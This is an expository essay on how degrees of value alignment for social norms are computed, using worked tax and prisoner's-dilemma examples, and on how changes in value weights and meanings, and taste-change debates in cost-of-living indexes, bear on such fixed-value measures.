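# Fixed value systems and value change in numerical measures of value alignment

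## How a degree of value alignment is computed

A degree of value alignment is a number that expresses how far a rule moves a society towards states that its members prefer, given their values. The idea comes from research on normative multiagent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies groups of interacting agents, human or software, and the rules that govern them. Designers of these systems want to compare rules before anyone has to live under them, for example to find out whether a progressive tax would serve equality better than a flat one, and by how much. The degree usually ranges from -1, where the rule works strongly against the value, to 1, where it serves the value as well as possible.

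In this literature, a norm is a rule that changes which actions are possible or what they lead to. For example, an income tax changes what happens when an employer pays a salary. A value is a standard, such as equality or privacy, by which an agent prefers some states of the world to others. Most agents hold several values and care about some more than others, so a measure also needs value weights, which give the importance of each value as a number or just a rank. The values of an agent or group, together with their weights, make up its value system.

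Nobody can compute "equality" as it stands. Somebody has to decide what to measure, and that decision is the value grounding: the rule that turns the name of a value into something measurable in a given setting. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, give the example of equality in tax policy, where it can mean an effective redistribution of wealth, and equality at home, where it might mean an even split of the chores. The value keeps its name in both places and what one would measure is completely different. Montes and Sierra hand this choice to the designer of the system, and the agents inside it have no say. (Other researchers try to learn weights and groundings from what people do, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).)

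### States, preferences and norms

Several later measures start from the formalism in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which first circulated in 2019. The formalism describes the world as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of transitions $T$. Each transition leads from one state $s$ through an action to a next state $s'$. A state is a possible situation of the whole society, which is in one state at any moment.

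Values are represented by a preference function, written $\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$, which gives a number between -1 and 1 for how much an agent $\alpha$ prefers the state $s'$ to the state $s$ with respect to a value $v$. A positive number means the move from $s$ to $s'$ is an improvement, a negative number means it is a loss, and zero means $\alpha$ is indifferent. Each agent has its own function, so two people who both value security can score the same change differently.

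These numbers should depend on facts about the two states, and only on the relevant ones. Sierra and colleagues therefore attach to each value a set of properties $\Phi_v$. If the value is equality between men and women, the set might contain equal salaries and equal parental leave. It would not contain the property that engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. The preference then takes the form

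$$\mathsf{Prf}_{v}(s,s') = f\big(P(s\models\Phi_v),\;P(s'\models\Phi_v)\big)$$

where $P(s\models\Phi_v)$ is the degree to which state $s$ satisfies the properties and $f$ turns the two degrees into a preference. The properties, the way of measuring them and the function $f$ together do the work of the grounding. Sierra and colleagues leave both $f$ and $P$ to future work, apart from an example, so the formalism settles where a grounding goes and says very little about how to get a good one.

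A norm changes the arrows of the map. Suppose that in a world without taxes, receiving a salary leads to a state in which you have your old money plus the full salary. A 20% income tax redirects that arrow to a state in which you have your old money plus only four fifths of the salary. Applying a norm $n$ to the whole map gives what Sierra and colleagues call a normative world, with new transitions and possibly new states. The preference function does not change, so people judge what they have exactly as they did before the tax.

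### From preferences to a score

A path is a chain of transitions in which each one begins where the last one ended. To score a norm, one takes the paths that exist once the norm applies, adds up the preferences over every transition on every path, and divides by the total number of transitions:

$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p\in paths}\;\sum_{d=1}^{length(p)}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(p_I(d),\,p_F(d)\big)}{\sum_{p\in paths} length(p)}$$

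Here $p_I(d)$ and $p_F(d)$ are the states at the beginning and the end of the $d$-th transition on path $p$. The degree of alignment is the average preference per step, so it lies between -1 and 1, as every preference does. To compare two norms, Sierra and colleagues subtract one score from the other and call the difference relative alignment.

Any world of realistic size has too many paths to list, and some worlds have infinitely many. In practice, one draws $x$ paths at random, each of the same length $l$, and divides the summed preferences by $x \times l$.

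Both versions treat all transitions as equally likely. Sierra and colleagues admit that this is false in the real world, where people don't choose their actions at random and norms make some states easier to reach than others. They suggest weighting the paths by their probabilities if these are known. One could also give more weight to states in the distant future if those matter more.

So far the score concerns one agent and one value. For a set of values $V$, the simplest course is to average the agent's preferences over the values:

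$$\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{V}(s,s') = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$$

For a group $G$, one averages over its members in the same way. Plain averages give the same result whether one combines the values or the people first, but with other methods the order can affect what the group "prefers", because each person may trade off security against privacy by a different rule.

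The plain average gives every value the same weight, $1/|V|$. Sierra and colleagues leave the aggregation function open, so a weighted average can be used instead. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) describes agents as having an internal hierarchy of values that does this weighting. In either case, the weights appear only in the aggregation function.

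### Three rounds of a taxed prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma that is small enough to do by hand. Two players, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6. If both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player gains nothing. The state of the world is the pair $(x, y)$ of the players' total gains so far, with $x$ for $\alpha$ and $y$ for $\beta$.

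The example compares three tax norms. Under the first, nobody pays tax. Under the second, an incremental tax, players pay nothing on a gain of 0 or 3, but pay 3 on a gain of 6 and 5 on a gain of 9. Under the last, players pay one third of every gain.

The value is equality, and Sierra and colleagues offer four preference functions for it. The most egalitarian one simply prefers states in which the gains are closer together:

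$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}} - \frac{|x'-y'|}{\max\{x',y'\}}$$

The first fraction is the inequality before the round and the second is the inequality after it. The other three functions include the player's own gain to different degrees. The last depends only on that gain, so it does not measure equality despite its name. Which tax scores best can depend on which of the four functions $\alpha$ holds.

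In an example game, both players cooperate in the first round, $\beta$ defects in the second while $\alpha$ cooperates, and both cooperate in the third. Neither player has anything at the start, so the formula divides zero by zero and we need a convention for this case. The natural one is to treat two players with nothing as equal.

| Round | Gains, no tax | Preference | Gains, incremental tax | Preference |
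|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both cooperate | (6, 6) | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 2: $\beta$ defects | (6, 15) | -0.60 | (3, 7) | -0.57 |
| 3: both cooperate | (12, 21) | +0.17 | (6, 10) | +0.17 |
| Average per round | | -0.14 | | -0.13 |

In the second round without taxes, inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, or 0.6, so the preference is -0.6. In the third round, the gap stays at 9 while both totals grow, so inequality falls to 9/21, which counts as an improvement in $\alpha$. The incremental tax scores slightly better overall because it takes more from the defector's 9 than from a cooperator's 6. The tax of one third gives the same score as no tax because it shrinks both players' gains by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

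One path proves little, but the order here matches the full simulation, in which Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds each. When one player stuck to a single move and the other chose at random, the incremental tax came first under this preference function and the other two norms tied. When both players chose at random, no norm did better than another, because random play already leaves the players about equal.

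The inequality at the end of one round is the inequality at the start of the next, so the middle terms cancel and the sum equals the inequality at the start of the game minus the inequality at the end. The same happens with any grounding that subtracts the level of one state from the level of another. The size of the score therefore depends on how long the game runs. A ten-round game that ended with the same inequality would score less than a third as far below zero, so a degree of alignment of -0.14 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for paths of the same length.

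### Scoring outcomes, or averaging differently

If the middle of the path cancels anyway, one might as well look at the end. Montes and Sierra do this openly. In their 2022 paper each value has a semantics function $f_v$ that grades single states from -1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of norms $N$ is the expected grade of the state in which a path under those norms finishes:

$$\mathsf{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(out(P_N))\big]$$

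The term $out(P_N)$ stands for the last state of a random path. Montes and Sierra ground equality in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. They set $f_{eq}(s) = 1 - 2\cdot GI(s)$ so that perfect equality scores 1. In the 2021 paper, they defend the shift to final states as the viewpoint of a policy-maker with long-term targets, who cares much more about where society ends up than how it gets there. A tax office might reasonably take this view, but people who have to live through the years in between may not share it.

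The choice makes a large difference to the score. The untaxed game above ends in (12, 21), which has a Gini index of about 0.14 and scores about 0.73 when graded this way. The incremental tax scores 0.75. The two norms rank in the same order as before, but the three rounds that counted as mild misalignment now count as strong alignment.

Montes and Sierra use their measure to search for good norms. In their simulation, 200 agents pay tax into a common fund and receive shares of it back, while ten try to evade payment. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the tax rates, the shares, the chance of catching evaders and the fines. In the 2021 results, the choice of value to optimise made a large difference. Norms optimised for equality scored 0.95 on equality but -0.28 on fairness, which was defined as evaders ending up in the poorest fifth of the population. Norms optimised for fairness scored 0.93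 on fairness and 0.60 on equality.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) stays closer to the original and recasts it as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in machine learning. This changes little, because the paper's version keeps deterministic transitions and leaves out the rewards that such a model normally has. The main difference is that Barez and Torr average within each path first and then across paths, so a short path counts as much as a long one. Suppose one path has a single step with preference -1 and another has four steps of 0.5 each. The formula of Sierra and colleagues averages all five steps and gives 0.2. Barez and Torr's formula averages -1 and 0.5 and gives -0.25. The two formulas agree when the sampled paths are of equal length.

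Their example is a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, in an unsafe state or in an accident. A norm of driving fast when it is safe gets about -0.22 for safety. A norm of always driving slowly is better and scores higher, but it gets only 0 even though the car stays safe, because this family of measures scores changes in safety and nothing improves. Under Montes and Sierra's version, with a grounding that grades the safe state at 1, always driving slowly would score 1.

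### Ranked values and taxonomies

Another approach starts with a list of candidate norms and picks the best combination. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) assume that a society has a partial ranking of its values and that each norm has a support rate between -1 and 1 for every value. In their example of an airport border, letting everyone cross freely gets 1 for free movement and -1 for safety. Montes and Sierra object that the method takes these rates as inputs without justifying them. They prefer to simulate a norm's effects and then grade the result.

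Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, go some way towards filling the gap. They grade actions first, by how praiseworthy it is to perform or to skip them under each value, and derive from these grades how far a norm that obliges, permits or prohibits the action promotes the value. They then turn the ranking of values into numbers, called relevance, and score a set of norms $\Omega$ by

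$$va(\Omega) = \sum_{n\in\Omega}\sum_{v\in V}\pi(v,n)\cdot r(v)$$

where $\pi(v,n)$ is how far norm $n$ promotes value $v$ and $r(v)$ is the relevance of the value. Since this is a sum, it can leave the range from -1 to 1.

The running example has agents who find garbage in their way. Civility ranks above timeliness, which gives the two values relevances of 2 and 1. An obligation to clean up whatever blocks your path promotes civility by 0.4 and timeliness by -0.5, for a total of $0.4 \times 2 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Permission to kick the garbage aside scores -1 for civility and 1 for timeliness, for a total of -1, so the obligation is better aligned. If only the ranking is swapped, the obligation falls to -0.6 and the permission rises to 1, which makes the permission better aligned.

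Osman and d'Inverno (2023) give the most attention to groundings, in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. Building on research in social psychology, they arrange values in taxonomies, or trees, with an abstract concept such as fairness at the top and more specific meanings further down. *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (2023) illustrates this with a community whose members help one another. Fairness there may mean that nobody asks for more help than they have volunteered, a property that a computer can check. Osman describes these properties, at the tips of the tree, as defining how to interpret and assess a value. The tree also records how important each value is, so it holds all the parts of a value system in one structure, whereas the formula of Sierra and colleagues keeps them separate.

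### Where the values sit in the formula

One can see those parts by writing out the sampled score for a single agent with weights $w_v$ that sum to 1, with $s_{d-1}$ and $s_d$ as the states before and after step $d$ of a path:

$$\mathsf{Algn} = \frac{1}{x\,l}\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{l}\sum_{v\in V} w_v\, f_v\big(P(s_{d-1}\models\Phi_v),\;P(s_d\models\Phi_v)\big)$$

The agent's values enter the computation in three places. The set $V$ lists the values that count, the numbers $w_v$ are their weights, and $f_v$ and $\Phi_v$ (with the measurement $P$) are their groundings. The step counter $d$ applies only to the states, so the agent judges every round with the same values, weights and groundings, even if the states differ greatly. A measure with this property assumes a fixed value system. In the prisoner's dilemma, the middle rounds cancelled only because the inequality at the end of one round was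 measured in the same way as the inequality at the start of the next.

The variants also treat values as fixed. Montes and Sierra's $f_v$ takes only a state as input. Serramia and colleagues' ranking of values has no date, even when the data behind it do. They rank religion against permissiveness in three countries using the 2017 round of the European Values Study, a survey repeated every nine years since 1981.

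The mathematics allows a designer to get around this by including the date, or the agents' current opinions, in the description of the state and making the groundings depend on that information. But the states in these worked examples describe gains, wealth, or the condition of a car, and don't include anyone's opinions.

The formulas hold the value system fixed, although their inventors recognize that values can change. Sierra and colleagues write in their background section that social values and their associated norms influence individuals, but norms cannot change the preference function they define. *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* assumes that the exact meaning of a value varies with context and over time. Barez and Torr list the continual evolution of societal norms and individual values among the things their formalism cannot track.

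## What the measure misses when values change

After someone measures a value, people can come to care about it more or less, or they can come to mean something else by it. In the weighted formula, a change in how much people care is a change in $w_v$, and a change in meaning is a change in $f_v$, in $\Phi_v$ or in the measurement $P$.

### Changed weights and changed meanings

The weight of a value can change without changing what the value means. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, give the example of a social media user who at first wants entertainment and later puts mental health first. Both words may mean the same to this user as before, and only the priorities have changed. Adding a value to the list or removing one also counts as a weight change, from zero or to zero.

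Grounding drift occurs when a value keeps its name but its meaning changes. The same review takes the example of honour from an earlier paper. Centuries ago, people expected a man to answer a threat to his honour with a duel. Many countries now treat duelling as a crime, yet people there still understand honour as a value. A measure that grounded honour in the number of challenges a man accepts would now be counting crimes in those countries.

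Both terms describe what changed and leave open why. A change is moral learning if it corrects a mistake or responds to better reasons or experience, and it is an induced change if the norm or AI system under evaluation caused it. A change can be both. Imagine a tax law that makes everyone's income public. Some people discover how little their neighbours earn and start to give equality more weight. The law caused this, and it may well count as learning too, since these people now know something relevant that they didn't know before. If the government had got the same result with a misleading advertising campaign, the change would be induced and nobody would have learned anything. (How to draw that line in harder cases is a separate problem.)

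A town's average weight on equality can rise from 0.40 to 0.45 because older residents die and younger ones move in, without anyone changing their mind. The group's score changes exactly as it would have if everyone had changed their mind.

Some changes in behaviour also only look like changes in values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes someone who normally cycles to work, drives one morning because of severe weather, and makes up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. Anyone who inferred this person's weights from that morning alone would conclude that the environment had become less important to them, although over the whole week their weights have not changed.

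### Two norms that each win people over

How much a weight change matters is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. Suppose that norm A scores -0.2 on equality and 0.5 on personal gain, while norm B scores 0.4 on equality and 0 on personal gain. If people give equality a weight of $w$ and personal gain the rest, the two norms score

$$\mathsf{Algn}_A = -0.2w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5 - 0.7w \qquad\qquad \mathsf{Algn}_B = 0.4w$$

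The scores are equal when $w = 0.5/1.1$, or about 0.45. Norm A wins below that point and norm B wins above it.

| Weight on equality | Norm A | Norm B | Better aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.16 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | B |

A designer who surveys people today and finds a weight of 0.40 will choose A, by 0.22 to 0.16. If nobody's values change, this is the right choice by those values.

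Suppose that living under a norm gradually changes people's values. Under B, people get used to small differences in income and find large ones more and more objectionable, so the weight they give equality rises to 0.50. Under A, they get used to competing, and the weight falls to 0.30. Each group then prefers the norm it has lived under, because that norm scores higher by the values the group now holds. B scores 0.20 to A's 0.15 among people who have lived under B, and A scores 0.29 to B's 0.12 among people who have lived under A.

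This makes a follow-up survey much less informative than it seems. Suppose the designer adopts A, surveys people again ten years later, and finds that A's lead over B has grown from 0.06 to 0.17. This result does little to confirm the choice, because B would have been ahead in the second survey if the designer had adopted B instead.

The influence could also run the other way. People under A might tire of income gaps and raise the weight on equality to 0.50, while people under B might tire of sharing and lower it to 0.30. Each norm would then be less aligned than the other with the values it produces, and a society that kept choosing the better-aligned norm would switch back and forth forever. The fixed measure gives A 0.22 and B 0.16 in both of these cases, and also when the norms have no influence, because its weight on equality does not depend on the norm.

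Letting the weight depend on the norm, so that each norm is scored by the values it leads to, does not solve this problem. Norm A would get 0.29 and norm B 0.20, but these scores come from people with different priorities, and nothing in the formula shows that 0.29 by one set of weights is better than 0.20 by another. A norm would also score higher for making people care less about whatever it does badly. If A led everyone to stop caring about equality, its score would rise to 0.5 even though its effect on equality was still -0.2.

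Some weight changes don't affect the ranking. In this example, the weight on equality could rise from 0.40 to 0.44 and A would stay ahead. A designer can calculate that the ranking flips at 0.45 without predicting how the weights will change. If it flipped at 0.80 instead, the designer could reasonably worry much less.

### Four readings of equality

Published results exist for changes of meaning. In the prisoner's dilemma simulation by Sierra and colleagues, all four preference functions are called "equality", but they rank the same three tax norms differently. The table gives the results for games in which player $\alpha$ always cooperates and player $\beta$ picks moves at random.

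| What $\alpha$ means by equality | Ranking of the tax norms |
|---|---|
| A smaller gap between the players | Incremental tax first, the other two tied |
| A smaller gap, provided $\alpha$'s own gain is not lower | All three tied |
| A larger gain for $\alpha$, provided equality is not lower | All three tied |
| A larger gain for $\alpha$, regardless of equality | No tax first, then the one-third tax, then the incremental tax |

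The incremental tax ranks first in the top row and last in the bottom row. How much the readings differ also depends on how people play. When $\beta$ always defects and $\alpha$ chooses at random, the incremental tax ranks first under the two middle readings as well as the top one.

Sierra and colleagues present the readings as differences in what equality means to different players. No player in their simulation moves from one reading to another, but extending their result to changes over time takes only a small inference. If $\alpha$ held the top reading this year and the bottom reading in ten years, the best tax would become the worst, even though the rules of the game and the way people play it stayed the same.

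That particular reversal is weaker evidence for grounding drift than it looks. The bottom reading leaves out the gap between the players, so someone who adopted it would have given up on equality while still using the word. One could equally describe this as a weight change, with all the weight moving from equality to personal gain.

The published order of the three norms is also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. When $\alpha$ always cooperates, $\alpha$ gains either 6 or nothing in each round. The incremental tax turns every 6 into a 3, and the one-third tax turns it into a 4. The bottom reading divides each gain by $\alpha$'s new total, so shrinking all the gains by the same proportion makes no difference, and the three norms should tie if the players start with nothing. Random differences between samples or a starting sum of money for each player might explain the published order,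 but the published table gives rankings without scores, so it is hard to say more.

Without the bottom reading, the disagreement is much milder. Under each of the other three readings, either the incremental tax ranks first or the norms tie, however the players behave. Someone whose idea of equality shifted among these three would never find that the incremental tax had become the wrong choice.

Two people who sincerely care about the same value can rank the same options in opposite orders. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings jobs. One person defends it because jobs help the community, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both appeal to the same abstract value, which Tzeng and Dignum call transcendence.

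Equality can also be measured as a proportion or as an amount, and economists use both kinds of measure. In another invented example, one tax leaves two people with 20 and 30, and a heavier tax leaves them with 4 and 8. As a share of the larger amount, the gap is a third under the lighter tax and a half under the heavier one, so the lighter tax is more equal. In money, the gap is 10 under the lighter tax and 4 under the heavier one, so the heavier tax is more equal. A society that switched from comparing proportions to comparing amounts would reverse its ranking of the two taxes without caring any less about equality.

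### When the meaning shifts halfway

It gets messier if the meaning changes while a path is still under way. With a fixed grounding that compares levels, the middle of the path cancels and only the beginning and the end count. With a changing one, that no longer works. Let $g_d(s)$ be how equal a state $s$ looks to people according to the meaning they hold at step $d$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\big[g_d(s_d)-g_d(s_{d-1})\big] = g_l(s_l)-g_1(s_0)-\sum_{d=1}^{l-1}\big[g_{d+1}(s_d)-g_d(s_d)\big]$$

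The last sum is new. Each of its terms is the difference between a state's grade under the new meaning and its grade under the old one. If the meaning never changes, every term is zero and we are again comparing only the end with the beginning.

The untaxed three-round game shows the effect of this. Suppose $\alpha$ divides the gap by the larger total for the first two rounds, as before, so these rounds add up to -0.60. Before the last round, $\alpha$ switches to dividing the gap by the combined total. The last round takes the players from (6, 15) to (12, 21), so inequality by the new measure falls from 9/21, or 0.43, to 9/33, or 0.27, and the round scores 0.16. The whole game adds up to -0.44.

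Yet by $\alpha$'s new measure, inequality rose only from 0 to 0.27 over the game. The remaining 0.17 comes from $\alpha$ switching measures between the rounds, when nobody gained or lost anything. It is unclear whether that 0.17 should count for or against the norm, a question that doesn't arise with a fixed value system. If the norm caused the switch, leaving it out hides one of the norm's effects. But including it credits the norm for making people more relaxed about a gap that hasn't changed.

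### Acknowledgements in the literature

Researchers who acknowledge that values change differ on what makes this difficult. Barez and Torr treat it as a problem of monitoring, which would require a technical and social framework that their formalism lacks. With monitoring, the designer could see that the weight on equality had fallen from 0.40 to 0.30 under norm A, and could then run the calculation again. But the designer could not tell from monitoring alone that A had caused the fall, which they would need to know to judge A.

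McKinlay and colleagues, who reviewed papers up to November 2023, sort changes in values by how fast they happen. The fastest come from changes in context. A care robot, for example, may have to act on different values with a patient than with the patient's family, and may have to switch between them as it moves from one room to the next. Changes among the stakeholders, the people whose values count, are slower and happen when new people join or existing ones change their minds. Changes in the values of a whole society are the slowest, taking years, decades or even centuries.

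This is useful for deciding how often to check on a system, but it helps less with the question of what a fixed value system leaves out. The robot's switch between rooms needn't involve any change in values, because a grounding applies to a particular setting. A designer can include the room in the description of the state and keep one fixed rule for each room. The slower categories don't separate members changing their minds from changes in who the members are, and either can produce the same average.

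In its discussion of motives for alignment research, the review recognises that AI systems may alter the values people hold, and treats this as one of the main worries. But its timescales of value change, which run from context through stakeholders to society, don't include the AI system as a source of change.

Tzeng and Dignum make the most direct criticism. They object to research that treats values as static, such as work that represents privacy by preferences fixed in advance. They cite Sierra and colleagues for a formal method of verifying that a system's implementation matches human values, but warn that even a system that passes such a test will drift from people's current values as those values evolve. They also point out that a concrete definition of a value can become outdated, which is very close to grounding drift.

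Tzeng and Dignum also argue that values and behaviour shape each other, which could explain induced change. If they are right, a norm that changes what people do can also change what they value, without anyone intending it. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question. Tzeng and Dignum don't offer a new formula, and they conclude that AI systems should reason about values over the long term.

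*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes values as "a stable set of cognitive principles" and, in the next paragraph, as "dynamically constructed notions". Both could be true if people's values hold steady from month to month but shift over decades. In that case, a measure that follows a path of ten steps can more safely treat values as fixed if each step is a day than if each step is a year.

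### The extended frame problem

A more ambitious argument is that a fixed grounding is bound to fail once a capable AI system is acting in the world. It builds on the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To reason about an action, a program needs a description of both what the action changes and what stays the same, but nobody can list every fact that moving a chair, for example, leaves unchanged.

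The extended frame problem applies a similar idea to values. People can only define a value in writing for situations they know or can imagine. A capable AI system creates situations outside that range, and may also change the habits of thought and speech that give words such as "helpful" or "private" their meaning. The system thus makes the definition that was meant to guide it out of date, and more capable systems do this sooner.

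If this is right, the system itself causes the drift, so designers can't solve the problem by waiting for society's values to settle before measuring them. That is a very strong claim, though, and it depends partly on treating two different failures as one.

A hospital might ground privacy in the number of unauthorised people who open a patient's file. If a shop then installs a system that can work out from people's purchases which of them are ill, the privacy score stays perfect because nobody opens a file, even though strangers learn about the illnesses. The meaning of privacy probably hasn't changed, since most of the patients would presumably have called this system an invasion of privacy if someone had described it to them ten years earlier. The system exposed a gap that was in the grounding from the start, and the designer can fill it by adding a property to $\Phi_v$.

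Suppose that people live with such systems for thirty years. They stop minding that others know about their illnesses and start using "privacy" for the right to decide what happens with that knowledge. The meaning of the word has then changed. Adding another property won't settle whether the shop does anything wrong, because the answer depends on whether we use the old meaning or the new one.

Both failures produce a misleading score, but only the second is grounding drift. New technology plausibly exposes gaps in old definitions, which is a reason to write better definitions and test them against unfamiliar cases. The argument can show that no fixed meaning could ever work only if the second kind of failure is common and AI systems cause it. Those are claims about how people respond to technology, and we can't establish them by reflecting on what a definition is.

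The argument is also much more plausible for large systems. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult every day might affect what they mean by "helpful", but a simulated tax in a society of 200 agents won't affect what anyone means by equality. The formulas in this literature have mostly been applied to small examples like the tax.

The old ranking can still hold when a value's meaning changes. No alternative scored higher than the incremental tax under any of the three readings that took equality into account. An outdated grounding would have produced the wrong score for the tax in those cases, but the same recommendation.

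Saying that an old definition no longer fits "privacy" only makes sense if some of the word's old meaning survives. If the meaning had changed completely, the old measure would still accurately measure a different thing that used to be called privacy. A designer could try to ground the value in the part that survives. With privacy, that part might be that people have some say over who learns what about them and what happens next, which is much harder to count than opened files.

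## The case for holding values fixed

One can accept that weights and meanings change and still want to score norms by a fixed value system. In the two-norm example, norm A scores 0.22 for people who give equality a weight of 0.40. If those people later move to 0.50, norm A still scores 0.22 at a weight of 0.40. On this reading, a degree of alignment is conditional on the stated values and doesn't depend on how long anyone holds them.

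The notation fits this reading well, because each score in the formalism is for a particular agent, and Sierra and colleagues describe alignment as subjective with respect to that agent. A designer could treat the same person in 2026 and in 2036 as two agents and compute a score for each. Anyone who complains that the 2026 score is out of date is then asking for the 2036 score, which the same formula can give.

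A fixed standard is also easier to audit. If a designer publishes the values, weights and groundings before choosing a norm, anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. If the designer can revise the weights along the way, an outsider who gets a lower score has to work out whether the norm did badly or the weights changed. A designer could also change the weights deliberately to hide a problem.

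A fixed standard also prevents a norm from scoring higher by changing people's values to suit it. Norm A's score would stay at 0.22 even if everyone living under it stopped caring about equality. But a system that maximises a score based on people's initial values may still influence those people or lock in their initial values.

### Splitting a change in score

The most technical argument for fixed values is that scores calculated under different values may not be comparable. When the weight on equality rises from 0.40 to 0.50, norm B's score rises from 0.16 to 0.20, although its effects stay the same. An official who announced that B's alignment had improved by a quarter would be describing a change in the public's values, and it is hard to say how anyone is better off at 0.20 than at 0.16.

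Requiring the weights to sum to 1 is also a problem, because they then show only how much the values matter relative to each other, not how much they matter overall. Suppose someone rates the importance of equality at 4 and of personal gain at 6, which gives equality a weight of 0.40. That weight rises to 0.50 if the rating for equality rises to 6, and also if the rating for personal gain falls to 4 instead. The person cares more about the two values taken together in the first case and less in the second, but the weights are the same in both.

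When outcomes change too, one can try to separate the two influences. Let $a_v$ be a norm's score on value $v$ alone, so that its total score is $\sum_v w_v a_v$. Between date 0 and date 1, the total changes by

$$\sum_v w_v^0\,(a_v^1-a_v^0)\;+\;\sum_v (w_v^1-w_v^0)\,a_v^1$$

The first sum is the outcome part, which measures the change in outcomes by the old weights. The second sum is the weight part. But one could just as well measure the change in outcomes by the new weights:

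$$\sum_v w_v^1\,(a_v^1-a_v^0)\;+\;\sum_v (w_v^1-w_v^0)\,a_v^0$$

Both versions give the same total but can divide it very differently. Suppose that over ten years B's score on equality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its score on personal gain falls from 0 to -0.3, and the weight on equality rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

| | Outcomes at the start | Outcomes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights (0.40 on equality) | 0.16 | 0.14 |
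| New weights (0.50 on equality) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

B's score rose by 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25. By the old weights, the outcomes got worse by 0.02 and the change in weights added 0.11. By the new weights, the outcomes got better by 0.05 and the change in weights added 0.04. So even whether life under B improved depends on which weights are used.

Averaging them gives an outcome part of 0.015, the same as measuring with a weight of 0.45. This result applies to people whose values are halfway between the old and the new, and there may be no such people.

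The numbers within each row of the table are comparable, because the weights are the same and only the outcomes differ. The problem comes from comparing numbers in different rows, so a defender of fixed values can say that one should compare only numbers in the same row.

### When tastes change

Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. A cost-of-living index measures how much a consumer's spending would have to change to make up for a change in prices. This is clear while tastes stay the same, but in 1968 Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell asked what it could mean for a consumer to be "just as well off as he was yesterday" if his preferences have changed.

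Their solution was to hold one set of tastes fixed and vary only the prices. Martin (2020), in *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement*, calls the result a conditional index. An unconditional index instead combines old prices with old tastes and new prices with new tastes, so it can rise or fall even if no price changes. Let $C(p,u;\varphi)$ be the least that someone with tastes $\varphi$ has to spend at prices $p$ to reach a level of satisfaction $u$. Martin splits the unconditional index into two terms:

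$$\ln\frac{C(p_1,u;\varphi_1)}{C(p_0,u;\varphi_0)}=\ln\frac{C(p_1,u;\varphi_1)}{C(p_0,u;\varphi_1)}+\ln\frac{C(p_0,u;\varphi_1)}{C(p_0,u;\varphi_0)}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the change in prices, judged by the new tastes, and the second is the effect of the change in tastes at the old prices. This has the same structure as the second split above, with prices in place of outcomes and tastes in place of weights. The taste term makes sense only if a given level of satisfaction means the same under both sets of tastes, and there is no way to tell from what people buy whether it does.

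Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, explain the case for holding values fixed with the example of a person who enjoyed cartoons as a child and enjoys coffee as an adult. Nobody chooses how old to be, so this person's choices never reveal which of the two pleasures was greater. But one can ask which of two budgets the person would prefer at a fixed age.

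The two kinds of index differ greatly in practice. Using retail scanner data on food and drink, Martin found that taste effects could outweigh price effects in the unconditional index, which then showed the cost of living falling where the conditional index showed a low or moderate rise. Indexes that used later tastes also rose faster than those that used earlier ones, by an average of 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year depending on the type of product. The choice of base tastes made little difference in an index of all consumer goods, where Martin could only adjust for tastes between broad categories.

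The economists Redding and Weinstein argued in 2020 that price indexes should count changes in taste, and that leaving them out overstates inflation by about 0.4 percentage points a year. Martin replies that this figure reflects a different target rather than an error, and that a consumer price index is generally supposed to be conditional. The data show how tastes for different goods changed relative to each other, but not how much tastes rose or fell overall, so Redding and Weinstein assume that the changes average out to zero. Making value weights sum to 1 is the same kind of convention.

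Statisticians could also update the weights at every step and add up the small changes, roughly as they do in chained indexes. Baqaee and Burstein point out that when tastes shift, the result depends on the path between the start and end dates, so officially measured real consumption can differ between two dates even if all prices and quantities are the same on both.

An alignment score with updated weights would have this fault too. If the scores in the table are grades of the state of society, a move from the left column to the right while the weight on equality is 0.50 counts as a gain of 0.05. If the weight then falls to 0.40 and outcomes move back to the left column, that counts as a gain of 0.02. When the weight returns to 0.50, everything is as it was at the beginning, but the running total has gone up by 0.07. Society could repeat this loop forever and score a gain each time. With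 fixed weights, the total for a full loop is always zero, which I take to be the best technical reason for fixing them.

### Response shift

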